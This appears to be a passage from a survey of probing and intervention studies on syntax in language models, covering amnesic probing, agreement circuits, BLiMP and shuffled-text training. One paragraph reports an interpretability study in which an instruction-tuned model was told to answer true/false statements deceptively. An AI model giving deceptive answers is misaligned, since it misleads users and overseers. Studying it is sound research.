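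Wu and colleagues (2020) used a method called perturbed masking to estimate how much each word in a sentence influences BERT's representation of every other word. To measure the influence of word *j* on word *i*, they masked *i* and recorded its hidden state, then masked *j* as well and recorded the hidden state of *i* again. They took the distance between the two vectors as the influence. A standard algorithm then extracted a tree from the table of influences for all pairs. The trees matched treebank annotation better than baselines without linguistic knowledge did. Because the method has no parameters to train, it can't learn the treebank's conventions, but it also can't learn to discount influences that aren't syntactic. For example, *fed* may affect the prediction for *dog* as much because people feed dogs as because of grammar.

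Neither method produces a full tree with named relations. *An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting such trees from the attention scores of several open-source language models without training an additional network. It does this by estimating mutual information, the measure favoured by Pimentel and colleagues. Attention scores do not include labels such as "subject" or "object", so a method of this kind still has to get them from annotation.

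### Parts of speech in sparse features

Sparse autoencoders come closer to revealing a model's own categories. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without grammatical labels, to convert a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then to rebuild the hidden state from that list. Nearly all the latents are zero for any given hidden state. Researchers hope that each latent will represent one recognisable thing, which the individual numbers in an ordinary hidden state rarely do.

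Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for parts of speech in the latents of an existing sparse autoencoder. They ran sentences from a treebank of mixed English genres through Llama-3-8B and took the hidden states at layer 30. The autoencoder turned each vector of 4,096 numbers into 131,072 latents. For each of 17 parts of speech, they trained a linear classifier to separate it from the others, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They ranked the latents by their positive weights and kept only as many from the top of the list as were needed for 95% of the category's words to activate at least one of them.

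The sets contained 498 latents in total, and a classifier using only those reached about 87% accuracy, almost the same as with the full list. Replacing half of the 498 with random latents lowered accuracy to 69%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 24%. No category corresponded to a single latent, and the sets overlapped a good deal. In simple test sentences, the sets were active on 94% of the words they should have picked out, but only 19% of their activations were correct. Categories with few members, such as determiners, needed fewer latents than nouns or verbs. Bondielli and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of word forms, which a few word-specific latents can cover.

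Classifiers chose these latents, so the usual controls apply. With a random tag for each word, accuracy was 54%, compared with 88% for the real tags. Bondielli and colleagues infer that word identity plays a minor role. Their other baseline, a probe on the model's starting vectors, also reached 88%, though those vectors contain no context. The drop with random tags shows that the classifier did more than memorise individual words, presumably because similar words have similar vectors. But the probe could reach the same overall score even if the model never worked out a word's part of speech from its sentence. Ambiguous words such as *drink* would be a better test.

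### Information that a model does not need

These controls test whether the information is present and whether it is really grammatical. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) asked whether its presence shows that the model uses it. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a chosen property, such as verb tense, could not help with the answer. Probes could still recover the property from the trained models' hidden states. A network may retain such information simply because it was in the input and training did not remove it.

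Shen and colleagues found a related case in a model they trained to recognise speakers. The encoding probe could explain almost all the variation in the model's top layers by speaker identity alone, but an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from those layers well above the baseline. Even with good controls, then, a probe score is not evidence that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

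## Removing or changing grammatical information inside the model

If BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, deleting that information should make its predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to read a property from the hidden states, deleted the information the probe used, and measured how well BERT could still predict words.

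### Erasing a property

A linear classifier that separates nouns from other words does so along some direction *w* in the space of hidden states. If *w* has length 1, this formula deletes the part of a hidden state *h* that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\, w$$

For example, if *w* is (1,0) and *h* is (3,2), the product *w · h* is 3, and subtracting 3 × (1,0) leaves (0,2). Every hidden state then has a zero in the first position, so *w · h* is always 0 and the classifier can't distinguish between hidden states. A new classifier may still be able to predict the property from the other numbers. Elazar and colleagues therefore train another one, delete its direction too, and repeat until the latest classifier's accuracy is at most one percentage point higher than always predicting the most common label would give. Each round deletes one direction per label, so for 12 coarse parts of speech,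 22 rounds deleted 264 of BERT-base's 768 directions.

Deleting a third of the directions might harm any model, whatever those directions encode, so the control deletes the same number of random directions. The table gives last-layer results in percent. Without deletion, BERT predicts about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, property deleted |
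|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels, parts of speech and entities all matter for word prediction. The evidence is good for parts of speech and entities, where deleting the property does far more damage than random deletion. It is weak for dependency labels, because deleting them lowers accuracy by 87 points, but random deletion alone lowers it by 82.

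BERT could see the words it was predicting in this experiment, so it mostly had to reproduce its input. When the words are masked, accuracy is about 57% before any deletion. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowers it to 33.3% (54.6% for the control), and deleting entity information lowers it to 48.4% (56.9% for the control). For dependency labels, the procedure removed all 768 directions, so the real deletion and the control both scored 4.7% and the comparison is uninformative.

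Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can find but BERT does not seem to need at this point. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet deleting the information does no harm when the words are visible and very little when they are masked. BERT may have finished using it by the last layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was clearly a poor guide to the effect of deletion, with a rank correlation of only 0.085. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated, especially as the number of deleted directions ranged from 22 to 738.

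The damage also varied by word class. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy on masked determiners from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT then often predicted a content word where a function word belonged, such as *rotate* instead of *and*. For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times after.

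### Which layers need parts of speech?

Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech first in the pipeline. To test this, Elazar and colleagues deleted the information from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run as usual. With the words visible, deleting coarse parts of speech lowered word accuracy most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 points. Deleting entity information also had its largest effect at layer 11, lowering accuracy by 31 points. The entity result fits the pipeline, but the part-of-speech result contradicts it.

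The contradiction may be less serious than it looks, because BERT can reconstruct deleted information. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it and scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. After deletions from higher layers, they scored 17 to 46 points below. An early deletion may therefore do little harm because several later layers can recompute the parts of speech. The large effect of deletion at layer 11 doesn't show that BERT computes parts of speech there, or even that it first uses them there.

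When the words were masked, deleting part-of-speech information instead did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. After a deletion at layer 2, later layers recovered little of this information. Probes on them scored between 33% and 42% at identifying parts of speech, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag. So which layers matter depends on whether BERT has to reproduce a word or work it out from context. Tenney and colleagues used visible words, as most probing studies do, but BERT mainly learned to predict masked ones.

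### What erasure removes and what it leaves

An ideal deletion would remove all the information about one property and nothing else. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their method only approximates this. A classifier uses whatever helps it predict the label, which may include features that merely occur together with the property. English has only a few determiners, for example, so a direction that separates them from other words probably also helps to identify *the* and *a*. BERT's failure to predict *the* may partly reflect the loss of the word's identity.

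They tested for such losses by attaching 32 numbers representing the correct label to each damaged hidden state and retraining the output step. After coarse parts of speech were deleted, restoring the label this way raised accuracy on masked words from 33% to 66%, above the original 57%. They take this as a sign that the deletion was selective. But BERT normally has to infer the part of speech of a masked word, so the correct label is a large hint, and accuracy could pass 57% even if the deletion had destroyed other useful information. For dependency labels, accuracy reached only 20%, so that deletion clearly removed much more than the label.

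Deletion can also leave information behind because it removes only what a linear classifier can find. Suppose that, along some direction, half the nouns have the value −1, the other half have +1, and all the verbs have 0. No single threshold separates the two classes, but a network that computes absolute values can separate them perfectly, and BERT's MLP sublayers are nonlinear. In some cases, after Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from one layer, probes found it more easily in later layers than in that layer.

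A more exact method could remove less unrelated information. A linear classifier trained in the usual way cannot beat a constant guess if the average hidden state is the same for every label. The erasure method LEACE is based on this fact. The averages for 41 dependency labels differ along at most 40 directions, so in principle deleting 40 directions is enough, compared with the 738 in the table. Deleting fewer directions would make the comparison with random deletion much more informative, although nonlinear traces like those in the noun and verb example could remain.

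Even a precise deletion gives the later layers vectors they may never have received in training. Predictions could then be poor because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because grammatical information is missing. Deleting random directions only partly controls for this. Hidden states may normally differ a lot along the directions a classifier picks, and deleting those directions would then move the states further from their usual range than deleting random ones does.

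### Changing the value instead of deleting it

When researchers change a grammatical property to its other value, they can use theory to predict which mistake the model should make. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, used sentences such as *The skater the officers love is happy*. The verb *is* stands outside the relative clause *the officers love*, so it agrees with *skater*. If BERT uses the clause boundary to choose the verb, changing the hidden state to wrongly encode the verb as inside the clause should make BERT choose *are*, which agrees with *officers*.

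They trained classifiers repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. All the verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, which rarely shows number in English, so the directions were unlikely to encode agreement. For comparison, they included sentences with nearly the same words but no relative clause, such as *My cousin liked the book and hated movies* alongside *My cousin that liked the book hated movies*.

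The change sets the sign of the hidden state's component along each direction. Suppose again that the direction is (1,0) and the hidden state is (3,2), and that positive values mean "inside the clause". Flipping the sign gives (−3,2), which means "outside". Ravfogel and colleagues also multiply the first number by 4 to strengthen the effect, which gives (12,2) for inside and (−12,2) for outside. The second number, which stands for everything else in the hidden state, doesn't change.

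They applied this to the masked verb in BERT-base, one layer at a time, and measured the error as the probability of the wrong form, *is* or *are*. Placing the verb inside the clause raised the error by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Placing it outside, where it belongs, lowered the error by at most 2 points, but the error had started at only 8%. In sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb before the change, placing the verb outside lowered the error by up to 16 points.

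The changes had no significant effect where grammar predicts none, such as in sentences without a relative clause or with two nouns of the same number. Changes along random directions didn't produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also had an effect on other types, though a weaker one, so BERT's encoding of the boundary is partly shared across types. Multiplying by 4 pushes hidden states outside their normal range, but other multipliers gave similar trends. If abnormal states alone explained the effect, they should have caused errors in the comparison sentences too.

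Probes could read the clause boundary well at every layer of BERT-base, but changing its representation had the predicted effect only in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8. A property that probes can read may therefore affect the output at some layers and not at others. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that, in the layers without an effect, their linear method could miss a nonlinear use of the same information.

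### How number gets from the subject to the verb

Another way to keep changes realistic is to copy values from a real sentence. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, studied agreement with this method, called causal mediation analysis. They first measured how strongly a model prefers the right verb. Let *y* be the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. The total effect of switching the subject between singular and plural is:

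$$\text{TE} = \frac{1}{y_{\text{singular}} \times y_{\text{plural}}} - 1$$

If the wrong form is 2% as likely as the right one after *the athlete* and 1% as likely after *the athletes*, the total effect is 1 / (0.02 × 0.01) − 1 = 4,999. For verbs directly after their subject, GPT-2 scored between about 1,000 and 5,000 depending on the model's size, though larger versions didn't consistently score higher. Models with random weights scored close to zero. Nouns between subject and verb, as in *the mother behind the cars approves*, lowered the effect. Adverbs in that position raised it, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming. Diego-Simón and colleagues had found the opposite in other models, where structural probes failed to identify the subject when adverbs separated it from the verb.

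To find where the effect arises, Finlayson and colleagues kept the sentence with *athlete* but set one neuron (a single number inside the network) to the value it would have had with *athletes*. The relative change in *y* is that neuron's natural indirect effect. If *y* rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the indirect effect is 0.5. They measured this effect for every neuron and averaged the largest 5% of effects in each layer.

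In GPT-2, the effects followed two patterns. When the verb came directly after the subject, the effects kept growing towards the top of the network. When anything separated the subject and verb, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model, showed both patterns, but XLNet showed only the second. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two mechanisms for agreement and XLNet has one.

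A single mechanism could be a simpler explanation for both patterns in GPT-2. When the verb immediately follows the subject, the model predicts it from the subject's own position, and number information there can go straight to the output. When a word comes between them, attention has to carry that information to a later position. If the altered neurons are at the subject, changing them in the top layers is then too late to affect the verb.

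In GPT-2, sentences with similar structures tended to share their most influential neurons, most clearly at layer 21 of 24 in the medium-sized version. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) applied the method to multilingual models and found that GPT-style models share such neurons between languages.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced the path in more detail in Gemma 2B, a GPT-style model from Google. They ran the model on pairs of sentences that differed only in the number of the subject and copied the output of one component at a time from one run to the other, as in the causal tracing of facts. Among the attention heads, head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect. It writes the subject's number into the hidden state at the last position before the verb. The MLP sublayer of the same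 layer then reads the number, mostly through a single neuron, number 2069. A positive value in this neuron promotes *are* and *were*, while a negative value promotes *is*, *has* and *was*.

The output of attention head 7 differs between singular and plural subjects mainly along one direction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction using English sentences, then added it to the head's output while the model processed Spanish ones. This changed the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction did the reverse. The model's other top predictions mostly stayed the same, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the change.

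This comes much closer to showing how a model uses grammatical information than deleting hundreds of directions does, because it identifies where the signal enters, what reads it, and what happens when it is reversed. The picture is still simplified, since another head, in layer 17, also helps to choose the right verb, and a third works against it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish verb only for plural subjects. They tested no other model families and no languages less closely related than English and Spanish.

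### Questions, clefts and other filler-gap sentences

Agreement links two words that are both in the sentence. In *I wonder what the lion ate*, by contrast, *what* is the object of *ate*, but the usual object position after the verb is empty. Linguists call *what* the filler and the empty position the gap. Sentences like *It was the gazelle that the lion ate*, called clefts, also have a filler and a gap, and many theories give the two constructions a shared underlying structure.

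Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models share something between them too. They used Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts. After *I know that the man liked*, a model should expect an object such as *him*. After *I know who the man liked*, it should expect a full stop. The intervention takes the hidden state *s* from the second sentence and copies its value along one direction *a* into the hidden state *b* from the first:

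$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\, a$$

With *a* = (1,0), *b* = (3,2) and *s* = (−1,5), the result is (−1,2). Training searches for the direction that makes the model continue the first sentence as if it were the second. Boguraev and colleagues then test that direction on other constructions. If a direction learned from questions makes the model predict a gap in *It was clear that the man liked*, the two constructions share something that affects the model's output.

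They found transfer between constructions. In sentences with one clause between filler and gap, it was significantly stronger at every word position than transfer to either of two controls. One control used the same continuations, a full stop or *him*, after verbs that do or don't take an object. It was needed because the search picks a direction by its effect on the output, and might find one that just makes a full stop more likely. The other control used subject–verb agreement.

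The shared mechanism isn't purely structural, however. Transfer was stronger when the fillers matched in animacy, for example when both were people, although *who* and *what* should behave alike in the syntax. Some constructions mainly passed their mechanism on to others, and some mainly received it. Boguraev and colleagues also report that the mechanism doesn't seem to generalise across clause boundaries, which is surprising because these dependencies can cross such boundaries, as in *What did she think he ate?*

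Pythia was trained on far more text than any child hears. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, therefore repeated the experiment on a small GPT-2-style model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. They compared questions, which are common, with rare sentences like *This robot, the student made*. They conclude that shared mechanisms may develop from this amount of text but depend on the particular words, and that the model still needs much more input than children, who show sensitivity to such dependencies at about 18 months.

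### Removing whole tokens from early and late layers

In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) revived the pipeline question with an intervention that needs no probe. For each token in a text, they check whether the angle between its vector and another token's vector predicts the other vector's length. They call the token a repelling magnet if vectors that point in a similar direction tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. In the early layers of BERT and four GPT-style models, function words such as *the* tend to be repelling magnets.

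Liu and colleagues then took BERT models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) for part-of-speech tagging and for judging whether a text is positive or negative. They removed strong magnets by replacing their vectors with zeros, targeting repelling ones in early layers and attracting ones in late layers. As a control, they removed the same number of random tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent.

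| Layer | Tagging, random tokens | Tagging, magnets | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 6.8 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| 12 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 69.6 |

They conclude that early magnets matter for syntax and late ones for meaning, as the pipeline account would predict. Removing early magnets does sharply reduce tagging performance, but at layer 1 it also lowers sentiment performance by 17 points more than removing random tokens does.

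The kind of word removed could explain much of the contrast. Function words are good evidence for the class of their neighbours, since *the* usually signals that a noun follows, but they are little help in judging whether a film review is positive. In the late layers of the sentiment model, strong attracting magnets tend to be words such as *stunning*. Removing them should hurt sentiment more than removing random words, whatever the layer. A control that matched the type of word as well as the number would help distinguish the two explanations.

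The late-layer tagging scores are also suspicious, because removing magnets and removing random tokens give exactly the same accuracy at layers 10 and 11. Liu and colleagues give the accuracy without any removal as 91.5% for tagging and 94.9% for sentiment, but judging from the table, they seem to have swapped the two figures. If tagging normally scores 94.9%, the removals at these layers didn't change accuracy, perhaps because the tagging model had few or no strong attracting magnets there to remove. In that case, the experiment doesn't show that tagging can do without such magnets.

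### Reading a probe's weights

A probe's direction can affect a model's output even if much of what the probe responds to has no effect on it. The evidence comes from a study of truthfulness rather than syntax. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had instructions to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Deleting the probe's whole direction at layer 20 reversed the model's answer for 18% of the statements, so the model used something along that direction.

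Tiwari and colleagues then split the hidden states into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both lists reversed about 12% of the answers, compared with about 6% for the 16 most closely aligned with the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the deletions hadn't simply broken it.

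The probe's weights were less misleading when Tiwari and colleagues took into account how active each feature was. Sixteen features chosen this way reversed nearly 18% of the answers, about as many as deleting the whole direction did. These results come from one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder, and probes for grammar may behave differently. A similar test on a part-of-speech probe would show whether the features the probe weights most are also the ones that change the model's choice of words.

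## Comparing probe results with grammatical behaviour

Researchers can also compare probe results with a model's grammatical behaviour without changing anything inside the model. If the trees that probes find reflect what a model has learned about syntax, models that yield more accurate trees should make fewer grammatical mistakes. Testing this requires a separate measure of grammar that uses only the probabilities a model assigns to words.

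### Scoring minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one detail, one grammatical and the other not, such as *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*. A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, assembled 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. For a GPT-style model, the log probability of a sentence *S* is the sum over its tokens:

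$$\log P(S) = \sum_{t} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

A model's BLiMP accuracy is the share of pairs in which this sum is higher for the grammatical sentence, so guessing would score 50%. Suppose a model gives *themselves* a probability of 0.05 after *Many girls insulted*, and *herself* 0.01. The first three words contribute the same amount to both sums, so the grammatical sentence has the higher sum as long as the full stop is about equally likely after either word.

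BERT-style models don't predict from left to right, so researchers usually mask each token in turn and add up the log probabilities of the original tokens.

The test has to compare sentences in pairs because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. A short ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a long grammatical one. Warstadt and colleagues therefore kept the two sentences in each pair equal in length and nearly identical in wording. Unlike a probe, the test needs no labelled training data, so a good score can't come from anything a classifier learned.

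Warstadt and colleagues generated the sentences from templates with a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. Some are odd, such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*, but the researchers argue that both sentences in a pair are then equally odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. A thousand pairs from one template may therefore test less than a thousand pairs with more varied structures would.

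The large version of GPT-2 scored 81.5%, compared with 88.6% for individual people and 61.2% for a simple model based on counts of five-word sequences. GPT-2 was within about two points of people on subject–verb agreement but 14 points behind them on islands, the parts of a sentence where a gap cannot occur. Its accuracy on agreement fell by 22 points when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and verb, as in *The sisters of Cheryl bake*.

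Even a high score on one set may not mean that a model has learned the rule. In the sets on filler-gap sentences, models more or less succeeded when the bad sentence lacked a necessary gap, but failed when it contained a forbidden one. A model that had learned how *what* relates to its gap should get both right, so Warstadt and colleagues recommend checking several sets before drawing conclusions about a rule.

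### Do better trees go with better grammar?

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared BLiMP accuracy with probe scores in 32 open models of 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one are GPT-style, seven are BERT-style (not including BERT itself), and four are versions of T5, which reads text in both directions and then writes from left to right.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntax probes on automatically parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which matches distances between hidden states to distances in the dependency tree. The second, a variant of the first, rotates the hidden states and then rescales each dimension. The third, the head word probe, picks the word that each word depends on, so its score also depends on the direction of links. Before training, they subtracted each word's starting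 vector from its later hidden states to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning. They chose the best layer for the structural and head word probes on Penn Treebank sentences, and used the structural probe's layer for its variant.

Models with better hidden states overall might do well on both measures, even if syntax did not connect the two. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe, which takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts how far apart they are in GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. They tested it on 500 words, each in ten contexts, and its output for a given word hardly changed with the context.

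The main analysis fits a straight line through the 32 models:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \epsilon$$

Here *y* is a model's BLiMP accuracy, $x_1$ is the probe's average score on the grammatical BLiMP sentences, and ε is the error. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in accuracy across models that the line explains, with a small correction that can make it negative.

| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | *p*-value | Adjusted R² |
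|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotated and rescaled | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose UUAS is ten points higher tends to have a BLiMP accuracy 1.3 points higher. None of the three slopes differs significantly from zero. Adding the control probe to the regression lowers the structural probe's slope to 0.109 (*p* = 0.214) and leaves adjusted R² almost unchanged at 0.051.

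Agarwal and colleagues then ran the regression separately for 13 grammatical phenomena. The results were significant only for anaphor agreement, the rule that requires *themselves* after *many girls*. The structural probe had an adjusted R² of 0.268 (*p* = 0.019 after correction for multiple tests), and its variant had an adjusted R² of 0.364 (*p* = 0.002). For subject–verb agreement and filler-gap sentences, where a tree should help most, the slopes were slightly negative and far from significant.

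The researchers suspect that the anaphor result is a coincidence, because the control probe, which has nothing to do with syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms about as well (adjusted R² of 0.299). This is a reason for caution, but the general quality of the hidden states probably doesn't explain the anaphor result, since the control probe did not predict anaphor agreement and the structural probe's result remained significant after they added the control. The two structural probes' scores are closely related, so neither probe independently confirms the other.

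### Matching single links to single judgements

A probe's average score over a whole tree may hide whether it found the link that determines if a sentence is grammatical. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, the choice between *aggravate* and *aggravates* depends on the link from the verb to *prints*. Agarwal and colleagues selected four difficult BLiMP sets, two on agreement and two on filler-gap sentences, and checked whether the structural probe found the critical link in the same cases where the model judged the sentence pair correctly. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

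It is hard to tell whether a 50% match between the probe's results and the model's judgements reflects chance without knowing how often each succeeded. Suppose the probe finds the link in 30 of 100 sentences and the model judges 80 of the 100 pairs correctly. The highest possible match is then 50%, reached when all 30 are among the 80, so that both succeed in 30 cases and both fail in 20. Comparing the model's accuracy on pairs where the probe found the link with its accuracy on the rest would be more informative.

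Another of their tests avoids this problem. For each model and each of the 67 sets, they compared the average UUAS of sentences in correctly and incorrectly judged pairs. Only eight sets had significantly higher UUAS for the correctly judged pairs in at least five models. However, sentences from one template have similar trees, which leaves little room for UUAS to differ within a set.

### How much the missing correlation shows

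Thirty-two models is a small sample for a regression. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would detect it less than 40% of the time. These figures treat the models as independent, but the sample includes four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Three of the models are versions of ELECTRA, which doesn't learn to predict words, so it is unclear what their sentence probabilities mean.

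Still, a correlation of 0.57 would explain only about a third of the variance in accuracy. The study therefore supports Agarwal and colleagues' practical advice that tree probes are no substitute for testing a model's grammar directly.

The lack of a correlation across models is only weak evidence about whether any one model uses its syntactic hidden states. All 32 models could rely on these states to choose verb forms and still differ on BLiMP because some had learned from more text. A cause can operate inside every model without producing a correlation across them, so it doesn't follow that, as Agarwal and colleagues wrote, the lack of a correlation left no causes to investigate. They ran no interventions. When Ravfogel and colleagues changed how BERT encoded a clause boundary, its verb choices shifted as grammar predicts, and comparing average scores across models can't refute that result.

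### Training on shuffled sentences

Another weakness of comparing existing models is that they differ in size, design and training text all at once. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, kept the design fixed and changed only the text. They trained the base version of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on books and Wikipedia, either in normal order or with the words of each sentence shuffled so that none stayed in its place. For other versions, they shuffled runs of two, three or four words, keeping the order inside each run. They trained a final version on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so the text contained no information about which words occur together.

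They then probed all the models on normal sentences, using a probe that finds the word each word depends on, and tested them on grammatical choices. The probe scores are for the Penn Treebank. The test of subject-verb agreement uses Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected, with at least one noun between subject and verb. The other test uses minimal pairs by Marvin and Linzen. All figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

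| Training text | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe | Agreement | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 87.0 | 66.5 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| Runs of four words shuffled | 85.6 | 66.5 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| Single words shuffled | 79.4 | 57.2 | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Random words | 80.1 | 57.3 | 65.4 | 50.1 |

The model trained on shuffled four-word runs scores almost as well as the normal model on the syntax probes, but 24 points lower on choosing verb forms. The nonlinear probe found the right link for 80% of words in the random-word model, which could not have learned any grammar from its training text. The probe was trained on nearly 40,000 parsed sentences, so much of its score must come from that training, as Zhang and Bowman's results with untrained networks suggest.

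Some probes did show the difference between the models. On detecting whether two neighbouring words had changed places, the normal model scored 81.8% and the word-shuffled model 58.4%. But on tree depth, the word-shuffled model scored higher, at 40.2% against 36.0%. The behavioural results were also mixed. On a third agreement test, in which random words replaced the originals, the normal model scored 68.7% and the word-shuffled one 68.1%, with large variation between training runs.

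Sinha and colleagues also fine-tuned the models for practical tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. On average, the word-shuffled model scored only 3.3 points lower than the normal one. They conclude that models like BERT succeed mostly because they learn which words occur together, and question the claim that such models rediscover the classical pipeline.

The results support the first conclusion for those practical tasks, many of which require little grammar. They are weaker evidence that ordinary models lack syntax, because the normal model was far better than the shuffled ones at agreement across an intervening noun. Diego-Simón and colleagues pointed out that most dependency links join neighbouring words and that a model can learn a good deal about such links from runs of four words in their natural order, which could explain why the first two rows are nearly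 tied. The agreement test depends on longer links that shuffling destroys.

### A probe for grammaticality itself

Tree probes measure one part of grammar. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) probed directly for whether a sentence is grammatical. They looked beyond sentence probability because it depends on much besides grammar. *The key to the cabinets are on the table* has an agreement error, but people often make this mistake, and the sentence is probably more likely to occur than a long, correct one about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

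Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made a corrupted copy of each where they could. They inserted one to five random words, deleted one to five words, or shuffled a stretch of five words. For example, deleting two words turned *They allowed this country to be credible* into *They allowed to be credible*. For six GPT-style models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they trained linear probes to tell originals from copies using only the hidden state at the last token, which is usually the full stop. They then tested the probes on BLiMP and other collections of sentences with grammaticality labels. Linguists designed the errors in these collections to be far subtler than the corruptions in the training set.

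On BLiMP pairs, the probes scored the grammatical sentence higher 80% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Sentence probability, averaged over the tokens to remove the effect of length, was higher for the grammatical sentence 75% to 80% of the time. The gap was wider when a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence were drawn at random from all of BLiMP. The probes then scored the grammatical one higher 71% to 79% of the time, compared with 58% to 62% for sentence probability.

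In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was more accurate than sentence probability on subject–verb agreement (94% versus 82%), but less accurate on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the listener can supply (78% versus 86%). Although the probes were trained only on English, they beat sentence probability on most tests in six other languages, including Chinese and Japanese. On Dutch minimal pairs, sentence probability was more accurate in all four models that Wang and colleagues tested.

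To show that the probe doesn't simply recover probability, they also ran it on pairs where both sentences are grammatical but one is implausible, such as *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*. Sentence probability did better than the probe on these pairs. They then added sentence probability to the probe as an extra input, and the probe's accuracy didn't consistently improve. Probe scores and sentence probability were only weakly to moderately correlated, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.47.

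Wang and colleagues conclude that language models learn, to some extent, a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that is separate from likelihood. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on tens of thousands of labelled sentences, while sentence probability used none. But the comparison does show that the hidden states contain information about grammaticality that a sentence's total probability obscures.

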